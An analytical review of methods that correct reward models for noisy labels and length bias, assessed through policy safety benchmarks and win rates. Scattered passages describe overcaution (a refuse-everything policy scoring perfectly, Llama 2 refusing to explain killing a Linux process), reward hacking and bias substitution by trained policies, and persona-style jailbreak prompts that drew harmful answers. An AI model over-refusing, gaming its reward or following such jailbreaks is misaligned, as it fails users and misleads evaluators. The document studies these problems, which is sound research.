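The sizes of the safety gains match the reductions in MSE much less closely. CSGN achieves 75% of SelectiveRM's reduction in MSE, but only 4% to 38% of its safety gain across the six comparisons, including 17% on HarmBench with Qwen2.5-7B and 4% on FFT. ILDE achieves 84% of the reduction in MSE and 31% to 75% of the safety gain. The remaining reduction in MSE, from ILDE's 0.062 to SelectiveRM's 0.057, therefore came with 25% to 69% of the safety gain.

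The safer policy also shouldn't be credited to the lower MSE, because MSE can fall without changing the policy. Stretching the naive model's scores away from 0.5 would lower its MSE from 0.089 to about 0.055, slightly below SelectiveRM's. But GRPO would turn the stretched scores into the same updates as the original ones, so apart from chance the policy would still score 0.727 on HarmBench. If SelectiveRM really trains a safer policy, it must change something that stretching doesn't, such as how it ranks responses.

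Pan and colleagues attribute the naive policy's lower scores to reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in the reward model. Their evidence is two jailbreak prompts that request a second answer in the voice of a character without rules. The policies trained with the naive model, CSGN and ILDE refused at first and then gave the harmful answer in character, while the SelectiveRM policy only refused. These examples illustrate unsafe responses but don't show that the naive reward model taught the policy to give them, since the policy may have behaved the same way before training.

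The starting policies matter because some were probably quite safe already. The LLaMA2-7B policies' example responses open with the stock refusal of Llama 2's chat version, and even the naive policy was safe in 95% of HarmBench cases. Pan and colleagues say they started from the base versions of both language models, but a model with no safety training would be unlikely to be that safe after 20 training steps.

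### Larger gains when the noise depends on the response

Pan and colleagues repeated the comparison in the CleanRM paper, using label noise that varies from response to response. They trained two newer policies, Qwen3-8B and LLaMA3.1-8B, with GRPO and six reward models. CleanRM, TrainRef and FasTEN had access to some clean labels, and the other three did not.

| Reward model | MSE | R² | HarmBench, Qwen3-8B | FFT, Qwen3-8B | HarmBench, LLaMA3.1-8B | FFT, LLaMA3.1-8B |
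|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.086 | 0.652 | 0.665 | 0.287 | 0.522 | 0.399 |
| FasTEN | 0.066 | 0.733 | 0.689 | 0.354 | 0.611 | 0.432 |
| NDX | 0.060 | 0.757 | 0.705 | 0.401 | 0.635 | 0.509 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.057 | 0.769 | 0.727 | 0.432 | 0.648 | 0.544 |
| TrainRef | 0.057 | 0.771 | 0.749 | 0.443 | 0.667 | 0.559 |
| CleanRM | 0.049 | 0.803 | 0.794 | 0.515 | 0.696 | 0.582 |

Ranking the reward models by R² gives the same order as ranking them by safety in every column, and also on DAN. This is the best evidence from these teams that prediction error and policy quality are related. The naive baseline and the new method would be expected to fall at opposite ends of any published table, so the order of the other four reward models is more informative. A random order of those four would match their R² order only one time in 24, and the orders matched for both policies.

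The gains are again uneven in size. SelectiveRM and TrainRef differ by only 0.002 in R² and have the same MSE to three decimal places, yet TrainRef's policy is safer in all six comparisons, by 0.009 to 0.022. The difference in R² can hardly explain this. MAE is again a worse guide, since it ranks TrainRef ahead of CleanRM and FasTEN ahead of NDX.

Both papers report results for SelectiveRM, so comparing them shows how much the type of noise might matter. Its MSE is lower than the naive baseline's by almost the same amount in each, 0.032 with a single flip rate and 0.029 with response-dependent noise. The table shows the share of the naive policy's unsafe responses that SelectiveRM eliminated. This is a fairer measure than the difference in scores, because a policy that is already 95% safe has little room to improve.

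| Benchmark and policy family | One flip rate | Noise depends on the response |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, Qwen | 7% | 19% |
| HarmBench, LLaMA | 26% | 26% |
| FFT, Qwen | 7% | 20% |
| FFT, LLaMA | 17% | 24% |
| DAN, Qwen | 8% | 16% |
| DAN, LLaMA | 6% | 13% |

In five of the six rows, the correction helps more when the noise depends on the response. This difference is expected in theory, because only such noise can systematically rank a bad response above a good one. But the pattern could also come from differences between the policies, because the two papers used different generations of both language models. A conclusive test would train the same policy under both kinds of noise.

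### ImplicitRM and CausalRM

To test ImplicitRM, Wang and colleagues trained two policies that already followed instructions, Qwen2.5-Instruct-7B and Qwen3-Instruct-4B.

| Reward model | RMSE | HarmBench, Qwen2.5 | StrongReject, Qwen2.5 | WildGuardMix, Qwen2.5 | HarmBench, Qwen3 | StrongReject, Qwen3 | WildGuardMix, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.333 | 0.838 | 0.901 | 0.765 | 0.908 | 0.922 | 0.809 |
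| SDR | 0.275 | 0.885 | 0.914 | 0.818 | 0.942 | 0.942 | 0.853 |
| SelectMix | 0.257 | 0.903 | 0.944 | 0.841 | 0.958 | 0.953 | 0.867 |
| LaGAM | 0.247 | 0.906 | 0.941 | 0.837 | 0.951 | 0.959 | 0.870 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.229 | 0.926 | 0.971 | 0.883 | 0.982 | 0.987 | 0.897 |

The gains are much larger than SelectiveRM's. ImplicitRM eliminated between 46% and 83% of the naive policy's unsafe responses. RMSE correctly predicted most of the policies' safety ranking and separated the good reward models from the poor ones, but it was no help in choosing between LaGAM and SelectMix, two good ones with similar RMSEs. LaGAM's policy was safer in three comparisons and SelectMix's in the other three, and the difference was never more than 0.007.

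These gains are surprisingly large for this kind of corruption. The team hid positive labels at random, which wouldn't change how an ideal naive model ranks responses, so the safety gain must come from something else. The naive model may have learned a poor ranking because it had too few positive examples, which ImplicitRM could have helped with. But ImplicitRM also had a large lead in R² without its correction for hidden positives, so differences in tuning may explain part of the gain. Training a policy with that reduced version would have helped to settle the question.

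Wang and colleagues also report large gains for CausalRM, which corrects for noisy and missing feedback together, of 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench. In the ImplicitRM and SelectiveRM papers, such percentages are relative to the naive policy's safety score. If the same is true here, the naive policy scored at most 0.67 on WildGuardMix and 0.75 on HarmBench, since no score can exceed 1.

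Relative gains are hard to compare because they depend on the starting level. SelectiveRM's gain on FFT with Qwen2.5-7B is larger than ImplicitRM's gain on HarmBench in relative terms (23.7% compared with 10.5%) but smaller in absolute terms (0.051 compared with 0.088). The SelectiveRM policy still gave unsafe responses to 73% of the FFT prompts.

### Could the differences be due to chance?

On HarmBench with Qwen2.5-7B, SelectiveRM's lead of 0.018 over the naive baseline amounts to 36 of 2,000 cases. CSGN's lead is only six cases. If the results for the two policies are independent, the standard error of the difference between SelectiveRM and the naive baseline is

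$$\sqrt{\frac{0.727\times 0.273}{2000}+\frac{0.745\times 0.255}{2000}}\approx 0.014.$$

The lead is then only 1.3 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five.

This calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because both policies were tested on the same cases and probably gave the same kind of response to most of them. If they differed on 10% of the cases, the standard error would fall to 0.007 and the lead would be about 2.5 standard errors. Publishing the results for each case would show which standard error is closer to the truth. However, many test cases share a jailbreak template, so 2,000 cases provide less information than 2,000 unrelated prompts.

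Sampling error is not a serious concern for ImplicitRM. Its lead of 0.088 on HarmBench with Qwen2.5 is almost nine times the standard error, even if the results are independent.

Neither calculation covers differences between training runs. GRPO samples responses at random, so training the same policy twice on the same reward model gives two different policies. Neither the SelectiveRM paper nor the ImplicitRM paper reports repeated runs. Using three benchmarks doesn't replace repeated runs, because all three test the same trained policy. If one run produces an unusually cautious policy, it will probably score well on every benchmark.

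The four papers are not independent replications either. Licheng Pan and Hao Wang co-authored all four, and the SelectiveRM, ImplicitRM and CleanRM experiments use the same dataset and training algorithm, and mostly the same frozen reward model.

### A policy that refuses everything would get a perfect score

The SelectiveRM and ImplicitRM papers use the same instructions for the judge. Even a curt refusal counts as safe, and a response that supplies any of the harmful content counts as unsafe. Every test prompt is supposed to be harmful, so a policy that refused all requests would score 1.000 on every benchmark.

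Training could push the policy toward refusing more often. The reward models learn from ratings of how harmful a response is, and a refusal is almost never harmful. A more accurate reward model would give refusals high scores more consistently, even when the request is innocent. A policy that scores as safer on these tests could be better at recognizing harmful requests, or it could simply refuse more often. These tests would not detect unnecessary refusals like that of the Llama 2 model that wouldn't explain how to "kill" a Linux process.

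Developers could check for over-refusal by adding an ordinary helpfulness test and harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. Both teams measured prediction error on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback but trained policies only on PKU-SafeRLHF. The first two datasets would also suit policy training, since their ratings cover helpfulness and overall quality.

The policy results also lack some basic comparisons. None of the three tables includes the policy before training, so they don't show whether the naive reward model made the policy safer or less safe. None includes a policy trained with clean labels, which would show how much harm the corruption did and how much each method repaired. A third useful baseline would be a policy trained with FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, the existing reward model these methods build on. If that policy were equally safe without any of the new labels, the corrections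 would have little practical value for this task.

The training runs were also short. Both teams chose twenty steps to avoid overoptimization, which is sensible for a product, but it gives a policy little time to find rare responses that the reward model badly overrates. Those errors are the most likely to cause a collapse later. With longer runs, the gap between naive and corrected reward models could widen, or both could fail in the same way.

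### Corrections tested by win rate

Wang, Liu and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons using their unbiased reward model (URM) loss, which gives little weight to comparisons where the model strongly disagrees with the label. They then measured how often a judge preferred the responses these models selected. They used a dataset of helpful dialogue (HH) and a dataset of Reddit post summaries (TL;DR), and flipped 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels on top of any existing errors.

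For each prompt, a language model fine-tuned on preferred responses wrote 20 answers, and the reward model chose one. GPT-5 compared this answer with the language model's default output. The table shows how often the chosen answer won. The "known-flip" loss adapts the exactly unbiased correction for a given flip rate to comparisons.

| Labels flipped | Loss | Llama-3.2-3B, HH | Llama-3.2-3B, TL;DR | Qwen-3-1.7B, HH | Qwen-3-1.7B, TL;DR |
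|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Standard | 80.0% | 79.4% | 63.4% | 81.3% |
| | Known-flip | 79.9% | 77.3% | 65.7% | 76.8% |
| | URM | 81.4% | 82.8% | 67.6% | 81.5% |
| 20% | Standard | 78.3% | 76.4% | 55.5% | 76.2% |
| | Known-flip | 78.3% | 77.7% | 62.5% | 73.6% |
| | URM | 78.9% | 83.2% | 61.8% | 80.0% |
| 40% | Standard | 69.7% | 69.1% | 43.9% | 63.3% |
| | Known-flip | 72.4% | 68.6% | 52.1% | 64.7% |
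| | URM | 72.6% | 77.5% | 58.2% | 71.6% |

Flipping labels at a single rate introduces no systematic bias in the ranking, so with unlimited data it wouldn't change which answer the reward model chooses. In practice, this random noise can still damage a reward model's ranking. With the standard loss, flipping 20% of labels lowered performance by 2 to 8 percentage points, and flipping 40% lowered it by 10 to 20. For Qwen-3-1.7B on HH, the reward model's choices became worse than the default output.

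The results also suggest that a correction's usefulness does not come from being unbiased. For Llama-3.2-3B, the unbiased known-flip loss did little better than the standard loss, with an average win rate of 75.7% compared with 75.5%. URM averaged 79.4%, probably because the shape of its loss makes it harder for the model to memorize wrong labels. URM's advantage over the standard loss grew with the noise in most cases, from 0–4 points without added flips to 3–14 points at 40%.

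On UltraFeedback, where the paper doesn't mention adding flips, URM raised the win rate from 68.9% to 72.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 54.3% to 64.6% for Qwen-3-8B. The known-flip loss nearly matched URM for Qwen-3-8B, at 63.9%, but did worse than the standard loss for Llama-3.1-8B.

The team didn't use these reward models for reinforcement learning, but they did apply the same correction to DPO. With 40% of labels flipped, the corrected version won between 71% and 86% of comparisons with the starting policy, while standard DPO won between 55% and 70%. But the corrected version was already 5 to 14 points better without any added flips. Another method, IPO, doesn't correct for label noise but stops the gap between two responses from growing indefinitely. For Llama-3.2-3B, it achieved about 70% of the corrected version's average improvement over DPO. Much of the benefit may therefore come from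 avoiding extreme gaps, which doesn't require a method designed for noisy labels.

Wang, Liu and colleagues report win rates but no prediction errors for their reward models. Their experiments show which losses produce reward models that select better responses, but not whether a developer could have predicted which loss would do best from MSE or accuracy.

### A loss that doesn't need the flip rate

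URM requires a guess at the flip rate. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) avoids this by choosing a loss whose values for a correct and a reversed comparison always add up to the same number. Let $\Delta$ be the score of the response that is truly better minus the score of the other, and let $L(\Delta) + L(-\Delta) = K$. If a share $\eta$ of the labels is wrong, the average loss is

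$$(1-\eta)\,L(\Delta) + \eta\,L(-\Delta) = (1-2\eta)\,L(\Delta) + \eta K.$$

The last term doesn't depend on the model, and $1-2\eta$ is positive as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. The same model therefore minimizes both the noisy loss and the clean one at any such flip rate. One loss with this property is $\sigma(-\Delta)$, which is always between 0 and 1. The standard loss, $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, doesn't have it, because a confident mistake raises the loss far more than an equally confident correct prediction lowers it.

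The paper also proves that, in reward modeling, flip rates that differ between the two possible labels are equivalent to a single rate. For example, suppose labelers see the two responses in random order and make mistakes 10% of the time when the better response comes first and 30% of the time when it comes second. Each response is equally likely to come first, so the overall flip rate is 20% whichever one is better.

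When people sincerely disagree, a reward model trained with a symmetric loss learns which response is better but not by how much. The loss is lowest when the gap between the scores is as large as possible, whether 51% or 99% of people prefer one response. The ranking is enough for best-of-N sampling, but under a KL penalty the policy could give too much weight to responses that are only slightly better.

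The paper's main theorem about policies reflects this limit. It guarantees policy improvement for losses that are "classification-calibrated", meaning that minimizing them gives the right choice for each pair. Training under a KL penalty multiplies each response's probability by a factor that rises with its score. If the reward model orders all the responses to a prompt correctly, this shifts probability from worse responses to better ones, so the expected true reward can't fall. But the policy could still be far from the best one available, so this guarantee is much weaker than one of low regret.

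### When the preference model is wrong

A reward model can also misrepresent people's preferences when the labels contain no mistakes. The Bradley-Terry model gives each response one score, so it can't represent cyclic preferences. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. The scores would have to satisfy $r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)$, which is impossible. With equal amounts of data for each pair, the best fit gives all three responses the same score.

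*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by adapting doubly robust estimation to the policy itself. With enough data, the method gives the right result if either the preference model or the reference policy is correct. The reference policy, which generated the responses in the data, plays the same role as the propensity in a reward model trained on partial feedback.

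In simplified form, suppose the reference policy wrote two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to a prompt. Let $z$ be 1 if the labeler preferred $y_1$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\hat g(y, y')$ be a model's prediction of how often people prefer $y$ to $y'$. One can estimate how often a new policy $\pi$ would beat the reference policy by averaging

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\hat g(y,y_2)\big] + \frac{\pi(y_1)}{\hat\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}\,\big(z-\hat g(y_1,y_2)\big).$$

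The first term is the preference model's estimate, and the second uses real labels to correct it. Suppose the true win rate is 50% but the preference model predicts 60%. If the reference probabilities are right, the second term averages −10 points and removes the error. If the ratio is 25% too large everywhere, the correction averages −12.5 points and the estimate is 47.5%, which is still much closer to the true rate than 60% is. If the preference model is right, the second term averages zero whatever the ratio is.

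Xu and colleagues report better and more robust performance than existing algorithms, but their guarantee covers a wrong model of preferences, not wrong labels. If 20% of labels were flipped at random, a policy with a true win rate of 70% would appear to win 62% of the time. The same policy would still have the highest win rate, because all win rates shrink toward 50% in the same way. Noise that depends on the response could change which policy appears best, even with a correct reference policy and a perfect fit to the recorded labels. The ratio $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ also makes the estimate less precise as the policy moves away from the data.

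*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (2025) proposes VRPO, which keeps the usual reward model but adds an auxiliary model that predicts preferences directly, without scoring each response. The auxiliary model can represent cyclic preferences and other patterns that the reward model can't. VRPO uses it to reduce the variance of the reward model's estimates, so the same number of labels gives a more reliable result.

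Lower variance helps most when labels are scarce, which is also when random flips do the most harm to a ranking. But it doesn't remove the reward model's basic limitation. In the example with a cycle, a more precise estimate would still give A, B and C the same score.

### Learning whom to trust

*RE-PO* (2025) estimates each annotator's reliability while it trains the policy, and gives less weight to labels from annotators it considers unreliable.

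On MultiPref, a dataset with labels from 227 annotators, the method gave some annotators clearly lower reliability estimates than the rest, even when training started from the assumption that annotators are 95% or 99% reliable on average. The same pattern appeared with different language models, which suggests that it reflects something in the labels and not just the starting assumption.

*RE-PO* lowers an annotator's estimated reliability when their labels are inconsistent with the preferences the model has learned so far. Such labels could come from a careless annotator, but also from a careful one with unusual tastes or an expert who notices errors that most people miss. If the method discounts the expert, the policy may match the majority's preferences more closely and still give worse answers.

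## How are corrections for length and style bias tested?

A reward model can learn a bias even from uncorrupted labels. Annotators tend to choose longer, more heavily formatted or more agreeable answers, and a reward model trained on their choices can learn to reward these features even when they don't make an answer better. The naive baseline is an ordinary reward model trained on the same comparisons. Four published corrections have all beaten it on length-controlled win rate, which discounts the advantage of longer answers. The gains range from less than 2 percentage points to more than 20, and accuracy on RewardBench is a poor predictor of their size.

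### Why held-out accuracy can miss the bias

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found in *RRM* that the preferred response was the longer one in about 60% of pairs in a public collection of 700,000 comparisons. They point out that if the share were 80%, a reward model could reach 80% accuracy just by counting tokens. Test pairs from the same source would have the same pattern, so they wouldn't reveal the shortcut.

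Removing a reward model's length bias can lower its measured accuracy. Suppose half of the test pairs contain a clearly better response, which labelers choose 90% of the time. The other half contain two equally good responses, and labelers choose the longer one 70% of the time. A reward model that always ranks the better response higher and breaks ties by length has an accuracy of 80%. If it breaks ties at random instead, its accuracy falls to 70%, because it agrees with labelers on only about half of the equally good pairs.

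Researchers testing these corrections lack the clean labels available in simulations with flipped labels, so they look for pairs in which the longer response is worse, such as a short correct answer and a long wrong one. But a reward model that always prefers the shorter response would get a perfect score on these tests. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), the reward model with the strongest correction beat the next-best method by over 16 points on a benchmark's hard pairs but lost accuracy on the easy ones, presumably because length had helped it judge those pairs.

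### How the corrections work

RRM, short for robust reward model, adds training examples containing responses to other prompts. A response written for the prompt beats any response written for a different one, and two responses written for other prompts tie. Longer responses have no built-in advantage in these examples. Liu and colleagues kept the added examples that were difficult for an ordinary reward model, which brought the training set to 2.4 million examples.

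Liu and colleagues argue that their correction removes the influence of length and other features that don't depend on the prompt. But a flexible reward model could fit all the labels by ignoring length in off-topic responses and still rewarding it in on-topic ones.

CROME, from Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, adds rewritten answers. A language model lists the qualities that matter for each question, such as accuracy, then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one quality at a time. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. It also sees pairs of answers under an unrelated question, where it should give both the same score. If $\Delta$ is the gap between the two scores, the loss for such a tie is

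$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

which is lowest when $\Delta = 0$. The method doesn't require anyone to name the biases in advance.

*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) tests directly for length bias. When a reward model prefers a long response A to a short response B, GPT-4o-mini shortens A to the length of B while keeping its meaning. If the reward model then prefers B, A probably won because of its length. By this test, 47% of 49,861 pairs showed length bias, although the sample included only pairs in which the preferred response was clearly longer.

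They then fine-tune the reward model on the shortened A and the original B, with B labeled the winner. They also add pairs in which an original response beats an equally long version of itself with worse content. The new label for B comes from a reward model's scores, so it is only as reliable as that model is on responses of equal length.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, change the loss instead of the data. Their method, CARP, first trains a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from a response. The decoder learns from four answers to each prompt, most of them by different language models, so that it picks up what the answers share and not one writer's style. Its squared error $s$ is low when a response clearly reflects its prompt. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$,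 the reward model's loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)+k\,(s_w-s_l)\big).$$

With a sufficiently flexible model, this gives the ordinary reward minus $k\,s$, so responses that stray from the prompt lose points.

The constant $k$ is 64,000 for the larger of the team's two reward models, so a gap of 0.001 in $s$ changes the term inside $\sigma$ by 64. In one of the team's examples, $s$ is 0.7713 for an answer and 0.7767 for a padded version of it. If differences in training are of similar size, pairs in which the preferred response has the higher error would contribute almost nothing to training. CARP may therefore work largely by filtering the data.

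### Accuracy and tests on rewritten answers

On RewardBench, RRM raised average accuracy from 80.6% to 84.2%. Most of the gain came from the difficult chat questions (51.5% to 65.6%), while accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Srivastava and colleagues retrained RRM on a different dataset and got 82.5%, compared with 81.2% for the baseline and 87.8% for CROME.

CARP raised accuracy from 83.2% to 86.8% with the larger model, or from 83.1% to 85.4% if every category counts equally. Accuracy rose by 7 points on reasoning but fell slightly on safety. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to refusals, which can look off-topic when the prompt asks for something harmful. Their results use the value of $k$ that did best on RewardBench itself, which makes the gain look larger than it would on new data. With the smaller model, RRM did better than CARP when categories were weighted by size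 (75.5% compared with 74.5%).

Tests aimed at length show much larger changes.

| Test | Baseline | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| CROME: correct answer is at least 100 tokens shorter | 63.5% | 83.2% |
| Kim and colleagues: voters preferred a much shorter answer | 24.9% | 49.3% |
| CARP: prefers the shorter of two rewrites with the same content | 24.6% | 48.0% |
| CARP: prefers a long on-topic rewrite to a long one that drifts off topic | 50.0% | 64.2% |

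When two rewrites have the same content, the reward model should ideally choose the longer one 50% of the time, because neither is better. The baseline chose it about three times out of four, and CARP nearly eliminated this preference. But an accuracy of 49.3% on the voters' choices is no better than guessing. The correction by Kim and colleagues stopped the reward model from favoring long answers, but it did not teach the model to recognize good short ones.

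CROME also did well on reWordBench, which tests whether changes such as paraphrasing or added punctuation affect a reward model's rankings. It scored 73.1%, compared with 64.7% for RRM and 60.0% for the baseline. Three jailbreak rewordings account for about 60% of its lead over RRM, and it scored 31 points lower than RRM when the change was appended code.

Liu and colleagues tested for bias with a stock opening phrase that adds nothing to an answer, so any preference for it must be a bias. They added the phrase to 10% of the preferred responses in the training data, then inserted it at random into new responses. In best-of-N sampling, the ordinary reward model selected responses with the phrase more often than RRM did.

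### What a length-controlled win rate removes

AlpacaEval asks a language model to compare a policy's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed opponent. The judge tends to favor longer answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, correct for this with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\Big(a + \phi\,\tanh\frac{\ell-\ell_0}{\mathrm{SD}(\ell-\ell_0)} + g_x\Big).$$

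Here $a$ is the policy's general advantage, $g_x$ adjusts for the instruction, and $\ell$ and $\ell_0$ are the lengths of the two answers. Setting the middle term to zero gives the predicted win rate for answers of equal length. For example, if $\phi = 1$ and an answer is one standard deviation longer than the opponent's, this correction lowers a 60% chance of winning to 41%.

Adjusting for length makes the win rate harder to manipulate. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its own normal answers ranged from 22.9% when the model was asked to be concise to 64.3% when it was asked for detail. With the adjustment, the range narrowed to between 41.9% and 51.6%. Across 38 language models, the win rate's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes also rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

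The adjustment covers only length, so a judge's preference for bullet points or flattery still affects the results. It can also overcorrect. If a policy's longer answers win more often because they contain more useful information, the regression attributes that advantage to length and discounts it.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) warns that the estimate is also less reliable when a policy's answers are nearly all long or nearly all short, because the regression then has few answers of different lengths to compare. The estimate remains somewhat sensitive to length. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% depending on the requested length.

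### Accuracy gains and policy gains

The table compares the policies trained with each reward model. Win rates are comparable only within an experiment, because the opponents and starting policies differ between experiments. ODIN is an earlier correction that trains separate scores for quality and length, then uses only the quality score.

| Experiment | Reward model | RewardBench accuracy | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Mean length |
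|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, DPO | Baseline | 80.6% | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
| | ODIN | – | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 |
| | RRM | 84.2% | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |
| Liu and colleagues, best-of-64 | Baseline | 80.6% | 40.5% | 57.6% | 2,992 |
| | RRM | 84.2% | 62.8% | 63.0% | 1,770 |
| Srivastava and colleagues, DPO | Baseline | 81.2% | 52.4% | 77.7% | 3,572 |
| | ODIN | – | 41.5% | 38.5% | 1,866 |
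| | RRM | 82.5% | 56.2% | 79.6% | 3,774 |
| | CROME | 87.8% | 59.9% | 78.5% | 3,445 |
| Kim and colleagues, PPO | Baseline | 48.6% | 19.0% | 28.5% | 2,048 |
| | ODIN | 49.6% | 12.2% | 11.3% | 1,026 |
| | Rewrites, new reward model | 48.6% | 36.1% | 30.7% | 1,072 |
| | Rewrites, fine-tuned baseline | 50.6% | 37.2% | 32.6% | 1,118 |
| Lu and colleagues, best-of-8 | Baseline | 83.1% | 48.3% | 41.0% | 1,667 |
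| | CARP | 85.4% | 49.9% | 41.0% | 1,611 |

All four corrections raised the length-controlled win rate, and none lowered RewardBench accuracy. But the gains in accuracy were barely related in size to the gains in win rate. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, two reward models have the same accuracy of 48.6%, about chance, but the length-controlled win rate of one's policy is nearly twice that of the other's. CROME has the largest gain in accuracy, but RRM's paper reports a much larger improvement in the policy alongside a smaller gain in accuracy.

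The change in length is a better guide to the gain in length-controlled win rate. That rate rose by 17 to 22 points where a correction other than ODIN shortened answers by more than a quarter, and by 2 to 8 points where length changed by 6% or less. The difference is partly due to the measure itself, which adjusts for length. Raw win rates rose by at most 5.4 points. The main benefit in these experiments is therefore that the policy's answers are much shorter and about as appealing, or slightly more so.

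Shortening answers isn't enough, though. ODIN roughly halved the answers' length in two of the experiments, but both win rates fell below the baseline's. ODIN's accuracy in the experiment by Kim and colleagues would not have predicted these lower win rates. It was slightly higher than the baseline's on RewardBench and much higher on the voters' short choices (46.3% compared with 24.9%).

RRM's effect on length also depended on the experiment. With the training data that Srivastava and colleagues used, the RRM policy wrote longer answers than the baseline policy, which is consistent with the reward model still favoring length in on-topic responses. CROME chose correctly in far more of the pairs where the right answer was shorter, but its policy's answers were only 4% shorter than the baseline's.

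Bias matters more when the reward model selects from more responses. Increasing the number of responses from 8 to 64 raised the length-controlled win rate by 15 points with RRM but by less than 4 with the baseline. CARP's gain of 1.6 points in best-of-8 sampling could be due to chance, because the standard error of a win rate on 805 instructions is up to 1.8 points.

Accuracy on well-chosen pairs may predict a policy's reliance on length better than average accuracy does. *RM-Bench* (2024) tested reward models on concise correct answers paired with long wrong ones. Reward models that were more accurate on these pairs produced policies that benefited more from length control, which suggests that those policies relied less on length to win comparisons.

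### When a correction moves the bias elsewhere

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) warn that correcting for length may lead a policy to exploit another feature instead. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and subtracted a per-token penalty from the reward. They ran each setting four times.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
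| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended factual questions) | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same, so that test alone would not have revealed the harm. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. It is less clear that the policy switched to a different way of exploiting the reward model. A policy can shorten its answers by dropping caveats and explanations, which would make them sound more confident even if the reward model did not score confident answers higher.

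Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score on a fixed set of test responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or goes too far, even if the test includes the true rewards. This is because the outcome also depends on the starting policy. For example, a corrected reward model that ignores length but still favors confidence may do little harm to a policy that always sounds equally confident, but it would damage one that sounds most confident when it is wrong. Its test score is the same in both cases. The theorem doesn't show that such cases are common.

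A correction can also remove length bias on average but leave it among answers to the same prompt. The team retested Post-hoc Reward Calibration, a 2025 method that estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the trend. Across all AlpacaEval responses, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 in absolute value. Among answers to the same prompt, however, four of the five reward models now favored shorter ones, and three of those four had a stronger length bias than before the correction. On math problems, all five favored longer answers. Policy training compares answers to the same prompt, so the near-zero overall correlation was misleading.

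Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction with at least two starting policies and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. None of the 30 published studies they surveyed reported enough to rule out the possibility that the correction had shifted the bias, and 13 didn't measure whether the policy improved.

### When length is a merit

Longer answers are sometimes better, and people may want the extra detail. Dubois and colleagues note that AlpacaEval's designers originally did not control for length because human judges showed a similar preference for longer answers. If that preference reflects what people want, a correction that removes it makes the reward model worse. The drop in TriviaQA accuracy shows that penalizing every token equally can do harm.

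Rewrites help to separate a preference for length from a preference for information. When two answers have the same content, a consistent preference for the longer one can't be a preference for more information. CARP's baseline clearly preferred the longer answers in such pairs, so at least part of its preference for length was a bias. CROME allows for useful length, since its more accurate rewrites can be longer than the originals and still win. These methods depend on the rewriting model, which may drop a detail that some readers would have wanted.

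Tasks with checkable answers can test a correction without relying on a judge's preferences. On GSM8K's math problems, best-of-N sampling with CROME selected correct solutions more often than with RRM or the baseline, so CROME's benefit wasn't limited to higher ratings from a judge.

For open-ended questions, the right length depends on the request. *CoLD* (2025) describes an earlier method that scores length and quality separately and weights the two scores according to the prompt. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* argues that many prompts don't imply a particular length, and proposes stating a limit in the prompt so that evaluators can check whether the policy stayed within it.
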